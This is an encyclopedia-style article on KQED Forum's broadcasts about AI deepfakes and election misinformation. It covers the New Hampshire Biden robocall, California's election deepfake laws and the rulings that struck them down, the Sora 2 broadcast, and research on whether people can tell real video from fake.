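# Alexis Madrigal's KQED Forum broadcasts on AI deepfakes and election misinformation

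## Forum, its host and the warnings before the 2024 election

Alexis Madrigal is an American journalist who co-hosts Forum, the weekday call-in programme of KQED, San Francisco's public radio station. Since generative AI tools became widely available, several Forum broadcasts have covered the people who use them to fake political speech, pictures and video, and how these fakes affect elections. Madrigal presented some of these broadcasts, and his co-host Mina Kim presented others.

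Madrigal joined The Atlantic in 2010 and covered technology there as a writer and editor. In March 2020 he and his colleague Robinson Meyer started the COVID Tracking Project, a volunteer effort to compile US figures on the epidemic. KQED made him a co-host of Forum in 2021, after Michael Krasny, its host since 1993, retired. He and the novelist Robin Sloan also present KQED's AI podcast, *Dream Machines*, which the station advertises as equally wary of industry hype and doom.

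Forum runs live from 9 to 11 a.m. Madrigal hosts the first hour and Kim the second. Each hour usually covers one subject with one or more invited experts, and listeners join in by phone, email, social media or the chat platform Discord, as KQED's *Forum with Mina Kim and Alexis Madrigal* explains. Guests make most of the factual claims in such a programme. The host frames the subject and asks questions, which are weak evidence of the host's own beliefs.

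A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI to look or sound real. A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice. To make one, a customer gives recordings of the voice to a commercial service, then types what the clone should say. Hanna Rosin, a podcast host at The Atlantic, said in a 2024 festival talk recorded by Cascade PBS that cloning a voice cost about $10 a month and that a clone of her own voice had fooled her mother and her partner.

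The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the phrase "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake once fakes are common. This works even if nobody has made a deepfake, as long as the audience knows deepfakes exist. In March 2024 the Princess of Wales released a heavily edited family photograph, and conspiracy theories about her health multiplied. Marketplace's *AI manipulation and the liar’s dividend* (2024) treated the incident as a warning for the American election season, when people who had caught one doctored picture might start to doubt the rest.

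### Which broadcasts are Madrigal's

Transcripts show that Madrigal hosted two hours on AI fakery, both well after the 2024 election. The first, on 8 October 2025, covered OpenAI's video generator Sora. The second, on 25 March 2026, was KQED's *Social Media and AI Disrupt, Distort Iran War Coverage* (2026). KQED produces the transcripts by computer and has staff review them, but it publishes only the opening part of each hour, so later remarks by guests and callers are available only in the audio.

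An earlier Forum hour, the 9 a.m. interview with the journalist Evan Ratliff on 8 August 2024, probably belongs with these broadcasts. The programme data attached to KQED's page for another Forum broadcast, *Click. Scroll. Surrender*, credit Madrigal with that hour, though a credit is weaker evidence than a transcript.

Ratliff had cloned his own voice for a podcast called *Shell Game*. According to Radiolab (2024), he found a company that built the clone from his recordings and then connected it to ChatGPT, which supplied the words, so it could hold a conversation by itself. He spent six months tricking people into talking to it, according to Semafor's *Journalist Evan Ratliff’s new podcast spotlights the deceptive power of AI* (2024). KQED billed the Forum hour as a conversation with Ratliff and his clone, and promised to tell how several copies began talking to one another and made up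 a new life for him.

Although that announcement was not about elections, it is relevant to them because a clone that can answer back can do more than a recorded message. A campaign could use one to canvass thousands of voters at once in a candidate's voice, with or without the candidate's consent.

Eight days before the 2024 election, Forum's 9 a.m. hour covered campaign memes and whether the candidates' digital teams were reaching new voters or only confirming what people already thought. The time slot alone does not establish that Madrigal hosted that hour, since staff notes published with KQED's *The Growing Strength of the Christian Nationalism in Politics* list Rachael Myrow, an editor on the station's Silicon Valley desk, as a guest host of Forum. The available evidence suggests that Madrigal's contribution before the election was an hour about voice clones in general. The explicit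 warnings about the vote came from other Forum hours, and mostly from one guest.

### Hany Farid's warnings

KQED's Forum had already covered deepfakes in an earlier hour, *'Deepfake' Videos*, which compared them to the photographs from which Stalin had his enemies airbrushed and described them as a concern of national security experts. By 2023 the concern had shifted to the coming presidential campaign, and on 16 May KQED released a 55-minute episode titled "Deepfakes Are Getting Better. That Could be a Problem for the 2024 Election". The host of that episode is unconfirmed.

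The guests were Hany Farid and Scott Wiener. Farid is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who specialises in digital forensics, the detection of tampering in images and recordings. Wiener represented San Francisco in the California State Senate, which passed election deepfake laws the following year.

KQED's announcement, *Deepfakes Are Getting Better*, began with a 2018 video in which the comedian Jordan Peele imitated Barack Obama's voice while software matched Obama's lips to the words. Five years later, KQED told listeners, fake text, photographs, voices and videos had become far more realistic and easier for ordinary people to make, and "political organizations and pranksters alike" were using the tools. The hour was to cover what worried experts most, then the remedies companies and legislators were offering.

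Both kinds of user described in Forum's announcement had already been using AI that spring. In March, Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, typed a few prompts into an image generator and posted the resulting pictures of police wrestling Donald Trump to the ground. In April, the Republican National Committee answered Joe Biden's re-election announcement with an advertisement built from AI images of an imagined second term. Neither was much of a deception, since Higgins said openly that his pictures were fake and the committee labelled its advertisement as AI-generated.

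Farid gave his view at the end of July in an NPR interview that Connecticut Public (2023) carried. An Iowa advertisement had prompted the interview, because a group supporting Ron DeSantis had used a synthetic version of Trump's voice in it. Farid expected the technology to get better, cheaper and more common, but he put at least as much weight on how people view clips. He argued that people scrolling through social media do not examine a clip as a forensic analyst would, and that if it fits "our preconceived ideas", they absorb it despite its small flaws and move on.

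Farid's claim is more specific than the usual one about perfect forgeries. If he is right, a mediocre fake can work as long as it confirms what viewers already think. Better forgeries might also make less difference than people expect, since viewers weren't checking very hard anyway. Critics of the deepfake alarm later based much of their case on a similar conclusion.

Farid returned to Forum in 2024 for a conversation hosted by Mina Kim rather than Madrigal. They spoke on 2 March before an audience at the San Francisco Public Library, and Forum later broadcast the conversation as KQED's *Night of Ideas*. They discussed how easily anyone can make fake material with generative AI and what that does to democracy. In May 2023 KQED had said that deepfakes "could be" a problem for the election, but it now said they were "already affecting" it. Between the two conversations, someone had telephoned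 people in New Hampshire using an imitation of President Biden's voice.

### The New Hampshire robocall

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of the state's voters got phone calls from what sounded like Joe Biden. The recording opened with one of his pet expressions, "What a bunch of malarkey", then advised Democrats to save their vote for the general election: "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday." This was false, since people who vote in a primary can still vote in November. The state attorney general's office estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls went out. Whoever placed them also forged the caller ID, so that the calls seemed to come from Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run a campaign for Biden.

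The man responsible was Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's primary challengers. Phillips's campaign denied knowing anything about the scheme. Kramer had paid Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, $150 to produce the audio, which Carpenter said took him less than twenty minutes. After reporters identified Kramer, he said he had meant to alert the country to the dangers of AI, and boasted that $500 had bought him about $5 million worth of action.

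On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees American telephone networks, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers need the recipient's prior consent to use them. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million, and the FCC fined Kramer $6 million. New Hampshire also charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on every count in June 2025. His defence had argued that the primary was not a real election because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognise it.

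The fake Biden call gives mixed support to the warnings. Farid had been saying that deepfakes were cheap and easy to make, and a single consultant faked the president's voice giving false voting advice for a few hundred dollars. The call's effect on the vote is much harder to detect. Biden was not on the ballot, but he won the primary with roughly 64 per cent, all of it in write-in votes. Some voters may have stayed at home because of the call, but nobody has shown how many. The fake was exposed within a day or so, partly because the White House could deny that Biden had recorded it.

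### How much AI mattered in 2024

Some researchers had doubted the alarm before the vote. Mia Hoffman, who studies the effects of AI on democracies, urged listeners of *Democracy Decoded*, a podcast from the voting-rights organisation Campaign Legal Center, not to panic. She pointed out that a false message has to reach people before it can sway them, and that neither always happens. Stephen Richer, a Republican election official in Maricopa County, Arizona, was also a guest on the podcast. He had been using X to answer false claims about voting, one by one, since the 2020 election, and those claims had started before anyone could buy a voice clone for $10.

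*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, made the fullest case for the sceptics. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it a month after the election. Kapoor and Narayanan went through all 78 entries in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world during 2024 and assessed whether the maker of each had meant to deceive anyone.

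Kapoor and Narayanan found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. One candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a voice clone to speak to voters. Journalists in Venezuela had AI presenters read the news so that the government could not punish a human presenter. For the deceptive half, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what a video editor, Photoshop artist or voice actor would have charged to make the same content without AI, and the figure was never more than a few hundred dollars. They also cited a count by the News Literacy Project, an educational charity, in which "cheap fakes" appeared seven times as often as AI content. A cheap fake is real footage that has been slowed down, cut or falsely captioned without AI.

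From this Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that political lies had never been in short supply. In their view, people accept a false story because it suits their loyalties, and it need not be well made. Farid had also made preconceived ideas central to his argument. But he thinks an inattentive audience makes cheap fakes dangerous, while Kapoor and Narayanan see that inattention as the reason AI changes little. They would rather see effort go into the causes of distrust than into controlling the tools.

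The cost argument applies fairly well even to the New Hampshire call. A good Biden impressionist could have read Kramer's script, and faking the caller ID involved no AI. But the numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. A database of reported cases omits whatever nobody noticed, and fakes probably go unnoticed most often in private calls and messages. The tally of 78 also doesn't account for reach, so a deceptive clip with ten million views counts the same as an honest clip with two hundred. And a campaign that wants one fake can easily afford a few hundred dollars, but that price would matter to somebody who wants a thousand.

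A fake doesn't always have the effect its makers intended. In August 2024, Trump reposted an AI image of Taylor Swift posed like Uncle Sam and urging people to vote for him. When Swift endorsed Kamala Harris the next month, she cited the image as a reason for stating her real position in public, according to KQED's *Taylor Swift Endorses Kamala Harris*.

The better reply to Kapoor and Narayanan is that a list of deepfakes can't record the harm done by calling real events fake. Also in August 2024, Trump claimed that Harris had used AI to invent the crowd at her rally at Detroit's airport, though thousands of people had been there and plenty of journalists had filmed them. This was a pure case of the liar's dividend, since the claim involved no deepfake and cost nothing to make.

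In survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, published in 2024, the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from the liar's dividend. They showed people reports of real scandals, followed in some cases by the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. The claim won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had watched it on video. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was widely available, so it is unclear how long such claims will keep failing against video.

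## California's election deepfake laws and the court rulings against them

California passed its first law against political deepfakes, Assembly Bill 730 (AB 730), in 2019. It barred people from distributing manipulated video, images or audio of a candidate within 60 days of an election, according to the law firm Skadden's *California Enacts New Laws to Combat AI-Generated Deceptive Election Content* (2024). The law applied only to people who acted with actual malice, knowing the material was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was, and who intended to injure the candidate's reputation or deceive a voter. It exempted satire and parody, and allowed other manipulated material that carried a notice of the manipulation. Candidates could sue over unlawful fakes of their voice or likeness. The summary of existing law in the California Legislature's *AB 2655* (2024) indicates that AB 730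 was due to expire on 1 January 2027, so it would have covered both the 2024 and 2026 elections.

On 17 September 2024, seven weeks before the presidential election, Governor Gavin Newsom signed three more bills. Madrigal is not known to have discussed these laws on Forum. A June 2025 Forum hour on the federal Take It Down Act was about sexual deepfakes, and its listing does not include the host's name.

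### What the 2024 laws required

AB 2839 applied to any person, committee or other entity that knowingly distributed an election communication containing "materially deceptive content". The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024) defines this as audio or visual media that someone has intentionally created or altered digitally, so that a reasonable person would mistake it for an authentic record. An election communication could be almost any public message, paid or unpaid, about a candidate, a ballot measure or voting.

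The ban covered fakes of candidates that were reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral chances. It also covered fakes of election officials, other elected officials and voting equipment that were likely to falsely undermine confidence in an election result. The ban began 120 days before any election in California and, for fakes of election officials and equipment, continued until 60 days afterwards.

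AB 2839 also required malice, but it dropped the 2019 law's requirement of an intent to injure or deceive. Knowing that the material was false was enough to show malice. Satirists who clone a politician's voice for a joke could meet that standard, because they know the politician never said the words.

The law allowed a parody only if it carried a notice stating that it "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". On a video, the notice had to stay on screen throughout, in type at least as large as any other text. Candidates could publish fakes of themselves with a similar notice. News outlets could show a fake if they made clear that it wasn't real. The law imposed no liability on online services such as social networks.

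Candidates, campaign committees, election officials and anyone who saw or heard an unlawful fake could sue the distributor for damages and a court order to stop the distribution. They had to prove their case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil claims require.

AB 2655 placed duties on public websites and apps, including social networks and search engines, that had at least a million California users in the previous year. Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group that represents several of the law's challengers, quotes its provisions in the *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026). A platform had to give Californians an easy way to report materially deceptive content and answer each report within 36 hours. It had 72 hours to remove a reported fake if it knew that the fake met the law's conditions or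 recklessly disregarded that fact. It also had to take down copies of anything it had removed.

The removal duty ran from 120 days before an election until election day, or until 60 days after it for fakes of election officials. Some fakes that the removal rules didn't cover, including those posted too early, needed a label saying the material was manipulated and not authentic. The labelling duty ran from six months before an election until election day, or until 60 days after it for content about election officials or voting equipment.

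AB 2655 exempted satire and parody without requiring any notice. It also exempted news outlets that disclosed the fakery, and platforms did not have to remove candidates' labelled fakes of themselves. Candidates and officials who had reported a fake could ask a court to make the platform comply, and so could the state attorney general and local prosecutors. The law did not provide for damages.

AB 2355 was the mildest of the three. It requires electoral advertisements to disclose any content that AI has generated or substantially altered, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs bills to combat deepfake election content* (2024). The Fair Political Practices Commission, the state's campaign regulator, can enforce this by seeking a court order or using its other powers under California's campaign finance law. The announcement does not mention an exception for satire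 or a limit on when the requirement applies.

These laws regulated altered media, so none of them addressed the liar's dividend. Trump's claim that Harris had faked her Detroit crowd, for example, involved no altered media. AB 2839 also would not have covered the AI image of Taylor Swift, since she was neither a candidate nor an official.

### How the rules applied to the Harris parody

On 26 July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire as "Mr Reagan", released a mock campaign ad narrated by a voice clone of Kamala Harris. The narration described her as "the ultimate diversity hire" and said that Joe Biden had "exposed his senility at the debate". Kohls put the word "parody" in the title. Elon Musk reposted the video on X the same day, and it drew more than 100 million views. Two days later, Newsom wrote that it "should be illegal" and promised to sign a bill within weeks.

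The video appeared 102 days before the election, so AB 730, which applies only in the last 60 days, did not yet cover it. Even if Kohls had reposted it after early September, the law's exemption for satire and parody would have given him a defence. Harris would also have had to show that he meant to injure her reputation or deceive voters.

AB 2839's longer window would have included 26 July, but the law did not exist until September. For any later posting, the first question would be whether a reasonable person could mistake the video for a real Harris advertisement. If so, most of the other conditions were easy to meet. Harris was a candidate, she had not said the words, the fake words could plausibly damage her, and Kohls knew that the voice was fake. The word "parody" in the title would not have protected him, because the law required its own wording on screen throughout the video. Any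 viewer could then have sued him or anyone who knowingly reposted the video without the notice.

AB 2655 would have treated the same video more leniently, since it exempted parody without requiring a notice. But if Harris had reported it, X would have had to decide whether it was parody, and she could have gone to court if she disagreed. In any case, the law was not due to take effect until 1 January 2025. AB 2355 probably didn't apply either, because Kohls was a commentator imitating an advertisement rather than a campaign running one.

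### The lawsuits and the Section 230 ruling

Kohls sued minutes after Newsom signed the bills, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. The satirical website the Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, a California lawyer and blogger, later brought their own challenge. Rickert said the law had deterred her from posting AI images of Trump running from police, similar to those Eliot Higgins made in 2023. X Corp. and the video platform Rumble challenged AB 2655.

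The cases went to John Mendez, a federal judge in Sacramento. On 2 October 2024, he temporarily blocked AB 2839, fifteen days after it took effect, and California did not appeal. Neither of the state's two main new laws was therefore in effect during the last month of the campaign, so the 2024 election provides no evidence of whether they would have worked.

Mendez ruled on AB 2655 first, holding at a hearing on 5 August 2025 that it conflicted with Section 230, the US federal provision that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), issued on 20 August, permanently bars the state from enforcing the law against X and Rumble. Because Section 230 was enough to decide the case, Mendez did not rule on whether AB 2655 also violated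 the First Amendment. California then agreed not to enforce the law against any other online service that Section 230 protects.

Mendez reasoned that Section 230 bars states from penalising a platform for making a publisher's decisions about other people's posts, such as whether to publish, edit or withdraw them. Taking down a video is one such decision, and he compared adding a label to editing. He held that the duty to accept reports existed only to trigger removals and labels.

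The law's author, Marc Berman, argued that platforms needed a legal obligation to act because a realistic video of a candidate taking a bribe could spread just before a vote. *Governor Newsom Signs Historic Legislation to Shield Elections from Deceptive Online Deepfakes*, from Berman's office, added that many platforms were cutting their safety teams. Opponents answered that no platform could identify the fakes accurately. At least 866 people would count as candidates in the 2026 elections, and a reviewer might have only hours to establish whether any one of them had really said something. The law punished platforms for leaving up a fake but not for deleting a genuine clip, so deleting was the safer choice.

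California Attorney General Rob Bonta appealed in September 2025 to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In January 2026 his office asked the court to reinstate AB 2655, as MediaPost's *California To Court* reported. The state argues that the law requires platforms only to respond to reports, not to patrol their sites. It also argues that the law leaves platforms no editorial choice over the content it covers, so it cannot be punishing them for making one. That second argument is hard to accept, because it would let a state escape Section 230 by making its orders strict enough.

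The challengers replied in March 2026, and as of August the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's record of the case listed no hearing or decision. If the Ninth Circuit throws out the Section 230 ruling, the agreement not to enforce AB 2655 will end, but California's win might not last because the free-speech claims would come back. Mendez has already decided similar claims against AB 2839.

### The free-speech argument over AB 2839

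California defended AB 2839 as a way to protect voters. The Supreme Court has long recognised that states have a compelling interest in honest elections and in protecting voters from confusion. The state pointed to the New Hampshire robocall, and its expert witness argued that political deepfakes are hard to forget and spread too quickly for governments to correct. A defamation suit may also finish long after polling day, whereas AB 2839 gave cases brought under it priority on the court calendar.

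Supporters also said that the law was narrow. The campaign group Common Cause argued that only bad actors had anything to worry about, because the law required malice, applied only to fakes that would fool a reasonable person and was limited to the months around an election. This argument is weak for satire, because a parodist who knows that the words are invented already meets the law's definition of malice.

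Mendez agreed the state had a compelling interest but struck down AB 2839 on 29 August in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025). A law that restricts political speech because of its content must use the least restrictive means available, and he found AB 2839 did not. He considered the law viewpoint discrimination because it punished fakes that could hurt a candidate but allowed fakes that flattered one. Unlike defamation law, which compensates people who have suffered harm, AB 2839 let almost any viewer sue over harm that was merely "reasonably likely".

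The required notice was a separate problem because it would have filled the whole screen in many videos, and Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". This objection is strongest against the size of the notice. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reported in March 2026 that Kohls's video was still on YouTube, marked as parody and as "altered or synthetic content", so a smaller label evidently doesn't have to force a parody offline. California asked Mendez to strike out only the type-size rule, but he refused, reasoning that the notice would then single out satire while more harmful fakes needed no label.

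He also found the law too vague. A fake video of a candidate promising open borders might repel some voters and attract others, so nobody could know in advance whether it would harm the candidate's chances. The state's own lawyers told the court in 2024 that a voter could have believed the Harris parody was real, but at the August 2025 hearing the state's counsel would not say whether AB 2839 covered it.

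Mendez favoured counter-speech, or answering a falsehood publicly instead of suppressing it, as a milder remedy. The challengers' expert cited Community Notes, which X users attach to posts to correct them. California had to prove that such methods would fail, and Mendez held that it had not done so. His finding concerned the state's evidence and doesn't establish that corrections work well enough. Community Notes also can't be attached to phone calls, such as the fake Biden call.

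Mendez suggested that narrower laws might survive, such as a ban on false statements about the time, place or manner of voting, or on false speech that actually interferes with voters. Mendez also suggested allowing only candidates harmed by unprotected falsehoods to sue. A law against deceiving people about how to vote could plausibly cover the New Hampshire robocall but not Kohls's video, which gave no voting instructions. It would not cover Berman's example of a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe. That candidate would have to rely on defamation law and on voters believing the candidate's denial.

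California did not appeal the AB 2839 ruling, according to Alliance Defending Freedom. The order stops state officials from enforcing the law against Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rickert, but the law remains on the statute book. A viewer could in theory still sue another satirist, who could cite Mendez's reasoning in defence. AB 2355 was not part of these cases, so the rulings left its disclosure rule in place for AI advertising in 2026. A federal judge blocked Hawaii's similar law in January 2026. In September, another federal judge ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking Montana's law, as Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

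## The October 2025 broadcast on Sora and realistic fake video

On 8 October 2025, less than six weeks after Mendez struck down AB 2839, Madrigal hosted a Forum hour on fake video. On 30 September, OpenAI had released Sora 2, a program that turns a typed description into realistic video with sound, along with an app for sharing the results. By the day of the broadcast, the app was the most downloaded in Apple's App Store. Madrigal's guests were Max Read, a journalist and screenwriter; Alice Marwick, director of research at the technology policy institute Data & Society; and Jason Koebler, a co-founder of the news site 404 Media.

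Madrigal began by calling video "the gold standard for evidence", according to the transcript in KQED's *Deepfake Videos Just Got More Realistic…and More Dangerous*. But a few swipes on a phone could now produce fake surveillance footage of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, stealing from a Target store. Madrigal said some of the fakes were still "janky", but he thought real and fake video would soon be impossible to tell apart. He also admitted that part of him was "just technically impressed". A decade earlier, he had watched video generators that could do little more than predict that a moving train would keep moving.

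The discussion was about fake video in general. Nobody mentioned elections, candidates or voting in the published part of the transcript, though a guest or caller may have done so later in the hour. Marwick came closest when she said that hearing about someone's arrest for drunk driving is very different from seeing apparent video of it. Opponents could use such a video against a candidate, but she didn't make that connection.

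### How the app worked

Koebler explained that new users began by filming their own faces. They looked left, right and up, then read three random numbers aloud to capture their voice, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax. They could then type a description and appear in the resulting clip. About a year earlier, Koebler had been to an AI film festival where even films that had taken many hours to make had bad lip-syncing and awkward movement. He thought almost anyone could now do better with Sora in "about three seconds".

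OpenAI called the stored likeness a "cameo". Read said that users could let their friends, or anyone, put their cameo into new videos. Altman and the YouTuber Jake Paul had chosen to let anyone do so. Users who gave this permission didn't approve each video, so they could appear in scenes they would never have agreed to. They could withdraw access or remove videos later, but Nita Farahany, a law professor who made a Sora video of herself for a class, warned that a clip could cause harm once it had been shared.

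The Sora app's feed looked much like TikTok's. WAER's *Kiss reality goodbye* (2025) reported that it consisted of ten-second clips and that Meta had released a similar product days earlier. Users could not post real footage in the app, so everything they saw there was AI-generated.

### Marwick on safeguards and regulation

Marwick told Madrigal that when she wrote about online disinformation in 2017, she had not foreseen that people could make realistic video at the push of a button. Photoshop, memes and false rumours had already done harm, and she expected tools like Sora to do far more. She said people know that digital media can be altered but still tend to believe what they watch. The survey experiments on the liar's dividend partly support her, since politicians' denials did not work against video.

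Marwick worried about the social network as well as the technology. Facebook's history had shown that such networks need strong rules and a huge amount of moderation, but she thought OpenAI was adding guardrails "hastily" after launch. Michigan Public's *Sora gives deepfakes 'a publicist and a distribution deal.'* (2025) reported a related concern from online safety experts, who said OpenAI had recast deepfakes as a light-hearted plaything and recommendation systems were promoting them.

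Marwick was only partly right about the timing. OpenAI published a safety document, the *Sora 2 System Card*, on launch day. Every clip also carried a visible watermark and metadata identifying its origin, as 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* reported. But within hours, users were making videos of copyrighted characters, including Nazi versions of SpongeBob, and OpenAI cracked down only afterwards.

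On 17 October, OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request because users had made disrespectful ones, India McCarty reported for Movieguide. The cameo system did not protect historical figures, who cannot scan their faces or choose permission settings. Around the same time, an account on X began posting AI videos of women and girls being strangled, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled*. OpenAI's rules prohibited such violence.

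Madrigal told listeners that 404 Media had found at least one safeguard already broken, and he probably meant the watermark. 404 Media tried three watermark-removal websites, and all three worked within seconds. Rachel Tobac, chief executive of the security company SocialProof Security, said that other tools could defeat the metadata. Hany Farid called the removals "predictable" because the same thing had happened with earlier generators.

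Both still considered watermarks worthwhile because they can identify clips from people who make no effort to hide the source. Tobac also wanted social networks to detect and label AI video on upload and to hire large moderation teams. California's AB 2655 would have forced big platforms to remove or label some election fakes, but a judge had already blocked it.

In one clip that Tobac showed 404 Media, a woman tells a local news crew that she is going home because her polling place has shut. The clip looked real and had no watermark. Like the New Hampshire robocall, it could keep people from voting without changing their opinion of any candidate. The narrower kind of law that Mendez suggested could plausibly cover a clip like this.

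Marwick wanted regulation but considered the political climate "very anti-regulatory". The Take It Down Act, a federal law signed in May 2025, requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a request, though TIME reported that enforcement was not due to start until May 2026. The law does not address political fakes, but it does address the most common abuse. Farahany said that non-consensual pornography of women made up 90 to 95 per cent of deepfake videos made since 2018.

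Farid had worked on early versions of the act, but in Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast* he called the final version "a terrible law". He thought 48 hours was far too long on the internet, where "everything happens in the first 90 seconds", and he objected that the act has no penalty for false reports. He would rather make companies liable for harmful products. He thinks Section 230 probably doesn't protect the makers of AI generators, because what the generators produce is the makers' own content, not a third party's. If courts agree, a law aimed at generators could avoid the problem that defeated AB 2655, though it would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

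### Koebler on AI slop

"AI slop" means cheap AI-generated content that people produce in bulk for attention. Koebler said it had already flooded Instagram and TikTok, where it performed very well. He found Sora's feed "a little wholesome" by comparison, because he knew everything in it was fake. He said it was "exhausting" to work out which videos on Instagram were real.

That certainty ended when clips left the app, and users were sharing them on other social media from the first week. In one clip, a woman on the subway proposes to the stranger beside her, and he accepts. A copy without a watermark received almost five million likes on TikTok, and Tobac said many normally savvy commenters had believed it. She expected accounts like the one that posted it to earn as much as they could from payments to popular creators before platforms learned to limit slop.

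Koebler's complaint about mixed feeds has some experimental support. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, tracked the eye movements of 40 people as they watched real and AI-generated clips. Where people looked depended more on whether they believed a video was real than on whether it was. They concluded that merely knowing a video might be AI-generated can make people search for flaws instead of watching casually.

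His more optimistic claim, about a feed that is openly all AI, looks weaker. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) divided 100 people into two groups. One watched clearly labelled AI videos and the other watched human-made ones, then both watched more human-made videos. The group that had seen AI videos reported more doubt about whether the later videos were authentic, less confidence in their own judgement and less social connection. Labels may therefore prevent deception in one feed but still leave people suspicious of real footage elsewhere, although the study doesn't establish how long the doubt lasts.

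Some of that suspicion exists anyway. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), some people in every group thought their video had been digitally altered, even in the group that watched an unaltered one.

### Whether people can tell real video from fake

Madrigal had predicted that real and fake video would become impossible to distinguish. In November 2025, a month after the broadcast, Xue, Qian and colleagues tested 973 American adults on videos of everyday scenes for *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026). Each person watched 18 silent clips, half of them real and half from a pool made with Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney. On average, participants classified 62.5 per cent correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They did about equally well on real and AI clips.

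People detect some types of fake video much more easily than others. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 36 silent clips to 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video production. The participants recognised 79 per cent of the AI clips that animated a still picture, but only 43 per cent of those generated from a written description. They also mistook about half of the real nature clips for AI.

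The clips in *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) are closer to political deepfakes. Each is silent, lasts five seconds and shows one person speaking to a camera, in a studio or at an official briefing. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, recognised 76.0 per cent of the real clips and 52.6 per cent of the fakes. The same people recognised 74.5 and 69.8 per cent of the fakes in two other collections, made largely with older techniques such as face-swapping.

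Participants in *DF26* could tell fake clips from real ones to some extent, calling 52.6 per cent of the fakes fake, compared with 24.0 per cent of the real clips. The paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", therefore overstates the result. Average accuracy across both kinds of clip was about 64 per cent, close to the figure in the study by Xue and colleagues. For one generator, however, Madrigal's prediction had effectively come true. When LTX 2.3 animated a frame from a real video, participants called the result fake 25.2 per cent of the time, hardly more often than they did real footage. *DF26* tested seven generators, but did not include Sora.

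People do better under easier conditions. In *Real or Synthetic?* (2026), 36 people choosing between real and synthetic clips reliably identified the synthetic ones. *FakeParts* (2025) tested 80 people, who were 75.3 per cent accurate and caught obvious changes of visual style more easily than subtle edits. But someone scrolling through TikTok has no matching real clip for comparison, and nobody has told them to look for fakes. Farid made this argument in 2023, and it suggests that people may score higher in the laboratory than they would in daily life. However, most of these tests used silent clips, so participants could not use flaws in the voice or lip-syncing as clues.

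Confidence was a poor guide to ability in the study by Xue and colleagues. Participants ranked themselves almost 13 percentile points too high on average, and the least accurate quarter expected to get 59 per cent right but got 45. People whose certainty most exceeded their accuracy were also more willing to share clips they believed were real. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to doubt that viewers will stop fakes from spreading.

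Voice clones are at least as hard to detect. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners mistook a clone for the real speaker about 80 per cent of the time and correctly identified a voice as AI only about 60 per cent of the time. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) found that people performed significantly better than chance with both still faces and voices. So "impossible to distinguish" is still too strong as a general description, but a viewer's or listener's judgment of a single clip is not very reliable. By July 2026 even Farid no longer trusted his own eyes to verify images or video, according to WBUR's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026).

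Platforms cannot yet rely on software to detect these videos. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors, all trained on older deepfakes, on their new clips. The best scored 69.7 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, and several did no better than chance. When the researchers retrained one detector on clips from a newer generator, it scored above 93 on three of the four commercial generators. Retraining on a different generator gave much smaller gains or none, so a platform could not assume that an updated detector would catch the next model's videos.

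### Read on OpenAI's motives, and the end of Sora

Madrigal asked why OpenAI was making such an app, and quoted a joke that the company had gone from wanting to cure brain cancer to becoming it. Read answered that ChatGPT earned money from subscriptions, but had grown so fast that OpenAI was now chasing billions of users, as Facebook and Google had. If people became addicted to an endless feed, OpenAI could sell advertisements between the videos. Koebler added that people had been posting clips made with OpenAI's tools on other companies' platforms, whereas Sora kept them on OpenAI's own.

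Read also thought Sora was fun. His first idea was to prank his friends, and he compared the mood to the early years of Facebook and Twitter, when people were still finding out what each network was good for.

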